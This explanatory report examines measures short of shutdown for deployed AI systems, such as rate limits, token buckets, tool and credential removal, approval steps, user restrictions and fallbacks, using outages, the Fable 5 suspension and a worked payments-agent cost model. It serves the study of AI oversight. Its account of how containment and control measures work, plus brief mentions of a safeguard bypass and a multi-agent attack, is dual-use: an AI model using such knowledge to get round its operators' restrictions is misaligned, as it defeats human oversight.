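# Intermediate interventions between full operation and shutdown of deployed AI

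## What counts as an intermediate intervention, and how to judge one

When a deployed AI system starts to misbehave, the people responsible for it can shut it down, or they can restrict it and leave it running. They might cap the number of requests it serves, replace it with a weaker model, remove one of its tools, limit it to recommending actions for people to carry out, or require a person's approval before it acts. An intermediate intervention is a restriction that someone imposes on a deployed system while leaving part of its function running. Shutdown means ending all use of the system, temporarily or permanently.

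The usual case for intermediate interventions starts from dependence, the loss users would suffer if the system went away now. Once a company has built its work around a system, switching it off does damage, so the people in charge hesitate. A smaller measure does less damage, so they should still be willing to use it. This is plausible, but it may not hold for every measure, and a restriction that nobody minds may also prevent very little harm.

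### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system includes more than a model. A company might, for example, build a payments agent by connecting a language model to its accounts so that it can read payment requests, check them against invoices and send the money. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. Software around the model passes it each request, keeps track of unfinished tasks and turns its output into actions. The agent's tools are the outside resources it may use, here the invoice database and the bank's payment service, and its credentials are the keys and passwords that give access to those resources. The system also includes people, perhaps a clerk who looks at every payment above a certain sum.

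Engineers often call the surrounding software the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is all the code and configuration outside the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) divides the harness into eight components and warns against treating two of them, sandboxing and permissions, as one. Sandboxing sets the hard boundary around the files, networks and processes that the agent can reach. Permissions decide which actions inside that boundary it may take without asking. The two fail independently, so tightening the permissions does not fix a hole in the sandbox.

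Much of what an agent can do depends on this outer layer. The same model may have read-only access to a database in one company and write access in another, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that its effective power then differs although the model has not changed. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a harness setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. Most intermediate interventions are possible because people can change such settings without changing the model itself.

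That someone varies, because no single party controls all the parts. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual split for an agent that runs on rented computers: the cloud company hosts the machinery, the model provider controls the model, outside firms run the tools, and the application's owner supplies the code and data. The provider is the company that develops the model or serves it to others. The operator is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or process. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the operator picks the models and tools, sets the policies and issues the credentials.

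| Party | What it can change | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, the filters around it, user accounts, request limits | Send all requests to an older model |
| Cloud host | The computers and network connections | Disconnect the machines that run the agent |
| Operator | The choice of model, tools, credentials, human checks | Cancel the credential for foreign transfers |
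| Regulator | Nothing directly; it acts through the others | Order the provider to restrict the model |

The regulator's row depends on legal powers, which vary by jurisdiction. In the European Union, for instance, *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The firms that provide the agent's tools can also intervene. A bank, for example, can refuse the agent's payments regardless of what everyone else decides.

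The party that notices a problem may not be the one that can fix it. The operator of the payments agent sees wrong payments in its ledger but cannot change the model. The provider can change it, but may see a wrong payment only as ordinary, well-formed text.

### Changes after deployment and short of shutdown

An intermediate intervention applies to a system that people already use. In September 2026 Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Both decisions restricted a launch and took nothing away from the public, so they are little evidence of whether a company would restrict a product that customers rely on.

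Safeguards that are always on also fall outside the definition, even if they work the same way as an intervention. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets out rules for agents that manage cloud software. In the live environment, an agent may read freely, must wait for approval before changing anything, and may not delete anything. These rules apply from the first day, and users plan around them. If the same agent had been free to make changes and its operator added the approval rule after a week of problems, that would be an intervention. The framework also includes a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands the problem to a person after several failed repairs of the same object. Engineers install the breaker in advance, but it doesn't restrict the agent until those repairs fail, so it counts as an intervention when it trips.

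Incident responders separate containment, which limits the spread of damage, from remediation, which repairs the cause. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) applies this distinction to AI and notes that remediation may require changes to the model, followed by testing to check that the repair has not caused new faults. Retraining changes the model itself, so it falls under remediation. Intermediate interventions are a form of containment, used while a repair is being developed or when nobody knows how to make one.

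Herrmann (2026) uses a closely related notion of intervention in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. In his example, a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children walks past, and then the car carries on. Herrmann distinguishes this from an emergency stop, which ends the process, and from reconfiguration, which makes a lasting change to the system. He requires an intervention to be temporary and the system to resume by itself. The definition used for deployed AI has to be looser on that point, because a restriction may last for months and someone may have to decide when to lift it.

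Pressing a stop button does not always shut an agent down. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for judging how mature an agent is, calls for an emergency stop that ends work in progress. If a company rejects new requests but lets the agent finish the thousand it has already accepted, it has not yet shut the agent down.

One case from June 2026 began as a restriction on some users, became a shutdown, and ended as a restriction on what the model would do. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on June 9. Three days later the US government, which had learned of a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, ordered the company to deny access to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everybody because it could not reliably check nationality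 in real time. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic did not change the core model, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, so operators whose products could switch to it lost only some capability for three weeks. Operators without that option had no working product during that time. A provider's shutdown of a model can therefore be only a capability reduction for a system built on it, if the operator has a fallback, meaning people, older software or another model that can take over the work.

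### Five categories of restriction

O'Brien, Ee and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, call all such measures "deployment corrections". They sort them into five categories, the last of which is shutdown.

| Category | What it includes | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking particular people or groups, or admitting only an approved list | Only long-standing suppliers may submit requests |
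| Frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on calls to outside software, on users or on applications | The agent serves 5,000 requests a day |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Less working memory, output filters, removal of a dangerous skill, limits on autonomy | The agent drafts payments but cannot send them |
| Use-case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes uses, narrower models, limits on tools | The agent loses access to foreign transfers |
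| Shutdown | Withdrawal from the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, a ban on re-release pending review | No request reaches the agent |

The classification is slightly inconsistent. Limits on tools sit under use cases, while limits on autonomy sit under capabilities, although an operator may well see both as ways to stop the agent from doing something. The third category also includes retraining to remove a skill, which makes "deployment correction" a wider term than "intermediate intervention". Approval steps, where the agent acts only after a person consents, are not listed separately, probably because O'Brien and colleagues address the companies that develop models, and adding approval steps is mostly up to operators.

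Companies can combine the categories. *Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical in which a company raises the hourly cap on prompts, users build much more capable agents as a result, and some use them for political destabilisation and trade secret theft. The company responds with both a frequency limit and a user restriction, restoring the old cap for everyone except customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services and energy firms. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) uses the same five categories and describes them as lying on a spectrum.

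Open-source models are a large exception. O'Brien and colleagues say that their scheme covers models that people reach through an interface the developer controls, and that the restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-source models. Once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy, and the developer has no account to block or stream of requests to slow down. The same is true of a stolen model. Two kinds of intervention remain possible, though neither would stop a determined user with private hardware. An operator that runs a public model in its own business can still take away that system's tools or put an employee between it and its users. And because most large deployments run on rented computers, a cloud host could in principle find a harmful one and cut it off, as an appendix to *Deployment corrections* suggests.

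### Harm prevented, time to effect, survival under dependence

Three tests can distinguish a useful restriction from a symbolic one. The first is how much harm it prevents. The second is time to effect, the time from the first sign of trouble until the restriction applies everywhere it should. The third is whether the people in charge could still use the restriction once others depend on the system.

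Computer security has an older list of this sort in *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology manual by Cichonski, Millar and colleagues. O'Brien, Ee and Williams drew their own response process from this manual. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61* lists its criteria for choosing how to contain an intrusion: the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the need to keep services available, the time and resources required, how fully the measure works, and how long the solution will last. The three tests cover much of this list but omit the need to preserve evidence, which matters because a weaker model may stop producing the fault that investigators want to study.

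The harm an intervention prevents is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique that alarmed the government in over 99% of cases. It also says that several weaker models, some of them from other companies, could find the same software flaws. If that is right, the three-week suspension of Fable 5 prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own testing, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic also concedes that the classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before, but doesn't say how many.

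Time to effect matters most when the system is fast. In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in under an hour. A restriction that requires a meeting first would be almost useless against such a failure.

There is less evidence on survival under dependence. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, but O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. They expect companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as it gains users and moves into more sensitive work. Outages and the loss of human skills both affect how disruptive a withdrawal would be.

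A simple tally puts the harm and the cost on one scale. For any restriction, including none at all:

**daily loss = (actions per day) × (share harmful) × (mean loss per harmful action) × (share not caught) + (cost of work not done)**

The product of the first four terms is the harm that gets through. A rate limit lowers the number of actions. Removing a risky tool should lower the share of actions that are harmful, or the damage each harmful action does. An approval step lowers the share of harmful actions that nobody catches. Nearly all of these interventions raise the last term because they stop or slow some useful work, and dependence makes that term grow over the months. Time to effect multiplies the whole expression, because the old daily loss continues until the restriction takes effect.

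### The payments agent in numbers

Suppose the payments agent handles 20,000 requests a day, 0.2% of them go wrong at an average loss of $500 each, and nobody catches the errors in time. That makes 40 bad payments and a loss of $20,000 a day, or roughly $830 an hour if requests arrive evenly around the clock.

Suppose also that each request the company fails to process on the day costs it $2 in late fees and annoyed suppliers. Real backlogs get more expensive as they age, but a flat charge keeps the sums easy. If the company shuts the agent down and has no fallback, it delays all 20,000 requests and loses $40,000 a day, twice what the agent's errors cost. Shutdown would be cheaper only if the error rate rose above 0.4%.

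The company does have some people left. Thirty staff remain from the time before the agent, and what they can get through depends on how much the agent still does:

| Way of working | Requests per person per day | Total for 30 staff |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, without the agent | 100 | 3,000 |
| Carrying out payments on the agent's advice | 200 | 6,000 |
| Reviewing payments that the agent proposes | 400 | 12,000 |

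None of these totals comes near 20,000. With the agent off and everyone working by hand, 17,000 requests still wait and the company loses $34,000 a day, even if the staff make no mistakes and their wages add no cost. That is well above the $20,000 it loses by leaving the faulty agent alone.

The average request carries $1 of expected harm (0.2% of $500), and holding it back costs $2. A restriction that stops requests at random therefore loses the company an average of $1 per request stopped. To save money, a restriction must be targeted, meaning that it removes a larger share of the harm than of the useful work. In this example, the share must be more than twice as large. If a tenth of the requests accounted for half of the bad payments, the company could hold back just those. It would pay $4,000 for the delays and avoid $10,000 of harm, and the daily loss would fall to $14,000. How concentrated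 real faults are varies from system to system and has to be measured.

These calculations use averages, which mislead when a single action could be catastrophic. If one payment in a billion set off a chain of errors costing $1 billion, the expected harm would again be $1 per request, or $20,000 a day, the same as from the ordinary errors. But at 20,000 requests a day, the company would wait about 137 years on average for such an event. Its records would almost certainly not include one, so its estimate of the mean loss would be half the true figure. The company could also absorb forty $500 mistakes a day for years, whereas a single $1 billion loss might bankrupt it.

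For actions of that sort, it makes more sense to ask what the worst case is and whether anyone could reverse it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. O'Brien, Ee and Williams reach a similar view by considering speed. Nobody can take back the design of a new pathogen once a model has sent it to a user, so they would have an automatic filter block the text before it is sent. A restriction on such actions may be justified even when it does more harm than good day to day.

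## What dependence is and how it raises the cost of restriction

Dependence varies with the users as much as with the system. If two companies ran identical payments agents, one that still had a full payments department could switch its agent off tomorrow and pay everyone by hand, but one with only thirty people left in that department could not.

### Four sources of dependence

The most obvious source of dependence is the lack of a substitute system. The payments company may have thrown away its old software and signed no contract with a second model provider. It may also have too few staff, since thirty people cannot do the work of two hundred. Lost skill is harder to see because the payroll doesn't show it. If the agent has checked the invoices for two years, the thirty may no longer recognise a forged one. Finally, other processes may need the output on time. If the treasury department's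 software reads the agent's payment list at 5 p.m. to calculate how much cash to move, a late list causes problems outside the payments team.

These sources of dependence call for different preparations. A contract with a second provider won't help staff who have forgotten how to do the work, and regular practice won't let thirty people handle 20,000 requests.

### Volume, quality, autonomy and availability

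Users of the same system may depend on different things about it. Some need it to do a lot of work, some need the work to be good, some need it to run without supervision, and some mainly need it to be there when they turn to it. A restriction can spare one of these and remove another, as in these invented cases:

| What the user needs | Example | Restriction that hurts | Restriction that may hardly matter |
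|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | A company with 20,000 routine payments a day | A low cap on requests | A slightly weaker model |
| Quality | A law firm that checks a few difficult contracts | A weaker model | A cap far above the firm's usage |
| Autonomy | A programmer who leaves an agent working overnight | Approval before each action | A slower pace, if the work still finishes by morning |
| Availability | A help desk that must answer at any hour | Shutdown | A weaker model that can handle common questions |

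An interruption can waste more time when an AI agent is working unattended. Someone at a keyboard sees an error and tries again ten minutes later, but if an agent stops at midnight, its owner may lose the whole night. Hindustan Times' *Claude down?* covered an outage of Anthropic's Claude models on a Sunday night in August 2026 and quoted one user who expected people with looped tasks or agent workflows to "find their work undone in the morning". A new approval step could cause the same loss even with the model fully available, because the agent would stop at its first request for consent and wait until somebody woke up.

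Quality is also harder to rank on a single scale than the table implies. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, from the models ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI considered GPT-5 the better model, but many users saw the change as a loss. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner, and others had built their workflows around how it behaved. About a day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again.

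This was a product decision, and OpenAI might have resisted longer if it had removed the model because of a serious hazard. Still, it gave in within a day to users who already had a more capable substitute. These users depended on one particular model, and a test of coding or mathematics would not have detected that dependence. The dependence also weakened over time. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and said that 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

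### The outages of September and November 2026

Outages are the closest thing to an experiment on availability, because they take a system away from nearly everyone without warning. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail together.

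CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the outages' starting times from the providers' status pages, and ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* gives the times when the providers declared the problems over. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) puts the end of OpenAI's outage forty minutes later than ITPro does.

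| Provider | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13:23 | 16:16 | Mythos, Fable and Opus models, in the Claude chatbot, the coding tools and the interface that other companies' software uses |
| xAI | 13:30 | about 17:00 | Grok on the web, on phones and in other companies' software |
| OpenAI | between 14:43 and 14:58 | 16:15 or 16:55 | Parts of ChatGPT, including login, search, image generation and voice, and of the Codex coding tool |

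ChatGPT alone drew more than 340,000 complaints on the tracking site Downdetector, its largest total in over a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The number of complaints is a poor measure of loss, since a student who could not log in and a bank whose service desk stopped would each count as one. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the possible consequences included lost revenue, delayed decisions and breached service agreements, but he did not quantify them.

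Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, wrote that people working with coding agents that day had nothing to switch to because all three obvious alternatives were unavailable, but the timetable suggests this is slightly overstated. ChatGPT kept working for about eighty minutes after Claude's problems began, so a Claude user who already had an OpenAI account could have switched at first. All three services then had problems at the same time for roughly an hour and a half. Even then, Google's Gemini may have been an alternative. Downdetector recorded complaints about it, but Google had confirmed no general failure, and Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, quotes a user for whom one Gemini model was still running.

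Nobody has established why Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed together. SpaceX, which runs the computers behind Grok, blamed an outage at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX but has not said whether that outage caused its own failure. OpenAI described its failure as a routing error. Some users suspected that people locked out of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which is possible but unproven.

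A company whose fallback is a second provider may find that the fallback fails too. If the two providers rent the same computers, one fault can stop both. If a restriction on a popular model sends its users to a rival all at once, the rival may not have enough capacity for them. Testing the second provider under normal conditions would not reveal either problem.

The damage also spread to products built on the models. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, traced its own trouble to the failures of Grok and Claude, IBTimes Australia reported. Its automations and its agents for running and reviewing code all got worse, according to Lyon. The document service Notion had milder trouble in June 2026, when requests to Anthropic began to fail and it temporarily switched off the Claude models. iTech Post's *Notion Restores Anthropic Access Following Outage and AI Disruption*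 (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, lists the affected features as writing help, summaries, document analysis and workflow automation. Notion's customers lost some of the product's functions, whereas someone who uses a tool only for its agents loses most of what they pay for.

Claude failed twice on Friday 13 November 2026. The first failure, from 9:58 to 11:58 UTC, stopped people from logging in to the chatbot and to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Hindustan Times reported. Complaints peaked at 2,895, compared with a normal level of two, according to Newsbricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026). The second, from 13:09 to 15:38, slowed or broke the interface that other software uses, along with Anthropic's document, spreadsheet and security products and the agents it runs for customers. A separate Microsoft 365 outage that day cut Claude off from users' mail and calendars, so an office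 that depended on Claude to search its email could lose that function even while the model was working.

The two incidents lasted four and a half hours in total, within a period of less than six. Someone who gave up at ten, came back at noon and lost the connection again an hour later might reasonably have stopped trying for the day. Ten days later another Claude outage lasted 78 minutes, and IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic had a fix in place 18 minutes after its first notice.

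### Lost skill: the colonoscopy studies

An outage of a few hours can expose a lack of substitutes or staff, but it is too short to show much about skill. The best-known evidence on skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspicious growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

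The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was over 27 years.

Before they had the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

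The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so something else may have changed between them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but they also included more men, who have more adenomas. The link with AI remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

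A Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than counting adenomas.

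| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. The less experienced doctors had improved with the tool, but they showed no measurable improvement without it. A clinic that withdrew the tool would therefore lose some quality even if its doctors' own skills had not declined.

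The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian study is too small to rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval extends to a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. It also excludes growths under 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors may have become worse mainly at spotting small growths, which would fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas, and the Norwegian measure could have missed such a decline. Skill loss after a few months with AI remains plausible but unproven, and neither study covers people who have worked with AI for a decade.

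### What the fallback is worth

The outage reports count hours and complaints and leave staffing out, so the payments company has to serve as the example. Its agent handles 20,000 requests a day and does $20,000 of harm. Each request that misses its day costs $2, and one person working by hand clears 100. If the company shuts the agent down, the daily cost is

**$2 × (20,000 − 100 × number of staff)**

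for anything up to 200 staff, who could clear everything.

| Staff | Cleared by hand | Left waiting | Daily cost of shutdown | Agent error rate at which shutdown breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20,000 | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $20,000 | 0.20% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 17,000 | $34,000 | 0.34% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 19,000 | $38,000 | 0.38% |
| 0 | 0 | 20,000 | $40,000 | 0.40% |

At the agent's actual error rate of 0.2%, shutting it down is cheaper than leaving it running only if the company has more than 100 people. Most of the increase in the cost of shutdown came as the company shrank from 200 people to 30, and letting the last 30 go adds only $6,000 a day.

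Those last thirty jobs matter far more for small restrictions. Suppose the company holds back 3,000 requests a day, chosen at random, and passes them to its staff. Nothing is late, and the company avoids $3,000 of harm. With no staff left, the same restriction costs $6,000 in delays and still avoids only $3,000 of harm. The earlier figure of a $1 loss for every request held back at random assumed this second case, in which no one can pick up the work. Cutting the last thirty jobs makes shutdown about 18% more expensive, but it turns this restriction from a daily gain of $3,000 into a daily loss of $3,000.

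These figures ignore wages and assume that the staff make no mistakes. At the agent's error rate of 0.2%, six of the staff's 3,000 payments would be wrong and shutdown would cost $37,000 a day. If the staff had lost their skill and erred at 1%, their thirty mistakes would cost $15,000 and bring the total to $49,000, more than the $40,000 the company would lose if they processed nothing. Once their error rate passes 0.4%, a payment made by hand does more expected harm than one left waiting. A manager can't detect this by counting staff, but could by having them process a sample of requests without the agent every month, which would also keep them in practice.

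### Short outages and long restrictions

People can wait out a short outage. The payments agent receives about 833 requests an hour, so a three-hour failure leaves 2,500 in the queue. If the agent can handle up to 1,000 an hour, it catches up in 15 hours. An outage from six to nine in the morning would do no harm, because every request would still go through by midnight. After a full day's shutdown with thirty staff filling in, 17,000 requests would be waiting, and the agent would need more than four days to clear them.

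A flat charge of $2 per request also understates the cost of a long shutdown. Suppose each request costs $2 for every day it waits. The first day still costs $34,000, but the second costs $68,000 because two days' requests are now late. After ten days the total is $1.87 million, compared with $340,000 under the flat charge. The faulty agent would have done $200,000 of harm over the same ten days.

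Costs eventually stop rising like this because people adapt. Within weeks the company might connect its software to another provider's model, and within months it could hire and train staff. Suppliers might agree to later payment dates. A shutdown may therefore be inexpensive for a few hours, very expensive for some weeks, and tolerable again once the company has rebuilt a fallback. The outages of 2026 all ended within the inexpensive period, so they are weak evidence about a restriction that lasts a month. The three-week suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a closer comparison.

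A phase-out period lets users keep the system while they build a replacement, so that losing it is less disruptive. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, after the company had refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But he gave the Defense Department and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. The government allowed this delay even though it was in an open dispute with its supplier and wanted to look decisive, which suggests considerable dependence. Six months is a round political number, though, and may have little to do with how long a replacement would take. A federal judge in California blocked the order about a month later while Anthropic's lawsuit went ahead, so the phase-out was interrupted before anyone could see whether six months was enough.

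A six-month grace period is feasible when the objection to a system is political or contractual. If the payments agent were misdirecting money, that period would allow about $3.6 million of harm at the current rate. The company would need a restriction it could impose on the first day, while it looked for staff or another model.

The harm a restriction does also depends on how long people expect it to last. If the company expects the agent back on Monday, it will let the queue grow and hire nobody, which is sensible if the agent does return then. But if the provider postpones the date by a week four times, the company will have gone through a month of restriction after preparing only for a weekend. An early warning that the repair may take a month would annoy customers more on the first day, but it would give them a reason to start looking for a substitute.

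## Rate limits: slowing the system down

A rate limit caps how many requests, actions or users a system handles in a given time. A company can impose one without understanding the fault, which is useful on the first day of an incident, when the cause is often still unknown. But a simple cap restricts good and bad work alike.

### What a limit can count

| Limit on | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
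| Each user | A supplier may submit 20 payment requests a day | One person can open several accounts |
| All users together | The payments agent handles 14,400 requests a day | A few heavy users can take most of the allowance |
| Simultaneous agents | Only five copies of the agent run at once | Each copy may do more |
| Spending | Payments may total $1 million a day | Many small wrong payments fit under the cap |
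| Fleet size | A robotaxi company runs 50 cars by day | Each car is as dangerous as before |
| Speed of each action (compulsory delay) | The bank holds every transfer for an hour | Someone has to notice the fault within the hour |

A cap on prompts affects agents far more than people. Someone typing questions into a chatbot may send ten an hour, while an agent may need 400 calls to the model to finish one task. In a hypothetical from O'Brien and colleagues, agents built on a company's model are barely usable until the company raises its hourly cap, because they run out of prompts a few minutes into each hour. A strict rate limit can therefore remove a capability without changing the model. Limiting the number of agents matters most when they cooperate, as about 700 OpenAI agents did in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the evaluation organisation METR.

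A compulsory delay doesn't change the volume of payments. If the bank holds each transfer for an hour, all 20,000 still go out every day, with about 833 pending at any moment. Someone who notices the fault can cancel the payments still pending, but if nobody is monitoring the system, the delay only makes every payment an hour late.

### The token bucket

Engineers often enforce a rate limit with the token bucket algorithm. The tokens here are permits, not the fragments of text that language models process. Engineers set the bucket's capacity and the rate at which it refills. Suppose the payments company chooses a capacity of 100 tokens and a refill rate of ten a minute.

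1. The bucket starts full, with 100 tokens.
2. Every six seconds the software adds a token, unless the bucket already holds 100.
3. When a request arrives and the bucket holds a token, the software removes one and the agent processes the request.
4. If the bucket is empty, the request waits for the next token. In a stricter version, the software rejects it.

If 150 requests arrive together at 9:00, the first 100 go straight through and empty the bucket. The other 50 go through one by one, the last of them at 9:05. If nothing else arrives, the bucket is full again at 9:15. Over any period of *t* minutes the agent can process at most 100 + 10*t* requests, or 700 in an hour. Its long-run limit is 14,400 a day.

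The bucket's capacity matters more than its refill rate in a sudden failure. With a full bucket, a faulty agent could send 100 wrong payments within seconds and lose $50,000 before the limit slowed it. After that, the refill rate would limit losses to $5,000 a minute. A smaller bucket would reduce the first loss, but it would also delay harmless bursts, such as payments for invoices that arrive at the end of a month.

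A spending cap can use the same algorithm with dollars as tokens. Each payment removes its dollar amount from the bucket, so a bucket with a capacity of $20,000 would block a $1 million payment. A cap on the number of requests doesn't limit the size of each payment.

### How a backlog grows

The payments agent receives about 833 requests an hour, and the bucket lets 600 through. The queue therefore grows by about 233 an hour, or 5,600 a day. If the agent can handle 1,000 an hour once the company lifts the cap, it can clear only 167 old requests an hour, because new ones keep arriving.

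| Cap in force for | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request | Time to clear after the cap ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5,600 | 9 hours | 1.4 days |
| 3 days | 16,800 | 28 hours | 4.2 days |
| 7 days | 39,200 | 65 hours | 9.8 days |

A cap of 850 payments an hour would create no lasting queue, but it would prevent almost nothing on an ordinary day. It would help only if the agent suddenly tried to make far more payments than usual, such as 50,000.

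Rejecting surplus requests keeps the queue short, but the suppliers' software may resend them. The limiter then receives more and more requests although the amount of real work is the same. Programmers can reduce this problem by making the software wait longer after each failed attempt.

### Which harms fall with volume

Spam and small repeated errors fall roughly in proportion to volume. If the payments agent handles half as many requests, it should make about half as many $500 mistakes.

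A rate limit can shrink some cascades by far more than it cuts each step. If one person starts a rumour and everyone who hears it passes it on to four new people, the fifth round reaches 1,024 people. If a cap halves the forwarding to two people each, the fifth round reaches 32, a reduction of 97%. Fast cascades in trading or computer networks can behave similarly, because each action sets off others.

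Rate limits offer less protection against a single irreversible act. Suppose one request in a thousand would make a system do something catastrophic. At 20,000 requests a day, a catastrophe is practically certain. The daily probability is still above 99.99% at 10,000 requests and 63% at 1,000. The operator would have to cut the volume to about 100 a day to bring the risk down to 10%, and would face the same risk again the next day. A cap does somewhat better against the one-in-a-billion payment in the earlier example, since halving the volume doubles the average wait to about 274 years. Neither calculation applies to an attacker who knows which request to make, because one request is enough.

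### Why a uniform cut never beats both extremes

Let *f* be the share of the work that continues, *H* the daily harm at full operation, and *K* the daily cost of a shutdown. If harm and the cost of delay are both proportional to volume, then

**daily loss = fH + (1 − f)K = K − f(K − H)**

The loss is linear in *f*, so it is lowest either at full operation or at shutdown. If *H* is less than *K*, every cut increases the loss, and the company should leave the system alone. If *H* is greater than *K*, it should shut the system down. With *H* = $20,000 and *K* = $40,000, halving the volume costs $30,000 a day, which is less than a shutdown would cost but more than doing nothing. A manager who doesn't know whether *H* or *K* is larger can use a partial cut to avoid the more expensive extreme, but it will cost more than the cheaper one.

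A queue can be worse than both full operation and shutdown. The formula assumes that each request the agent leaves undone causes one late payment. At 14,400 requests processed a day, the agent does $14,400 of harm and the delays cost $11,200, for a total of $25,600. But if the company serves requests strictly in order of arrival, the wait passes 24 hours after about two and a half days, and every payment from then on is late. The delays then cost $40,000 a day, as much as a full shutdown, and the agent still does $14,400 of harm. Turning 5,600 requests away each day and processing the rest on time would be much cheaper.

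The straight line bends if the company can choose which work to drop. Suppose it delays the least urgent payments first. The least urgent costs almost nothing to delay, the most urgent costs $4, and the cost rises steadily in between, so the average is still $2. The total cost of delay becomes *K*(1 − *f*)², and

**daily loss = fH + K(1 − f)²**

The loss is smallest where *H* = 2*K*(1 − *f*), which gives a cut of *H*/(2*K*), or 25%. The agent then does $15,000 of harm and the delays cost $2,500, for a total of $17,500. Delaying one more payment would cost $1, the same as the harm the company expects to avoid by holding it back. The cut saves a modest $2,500 a day compared with full operation, which is cheaper than shutdown. The saving over the cheaper extreme would be largest if the error rate doubled to 0.4%, when full operation and shutdown would each cost $40,000 and cutting the volume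 by half would cost $30,000.

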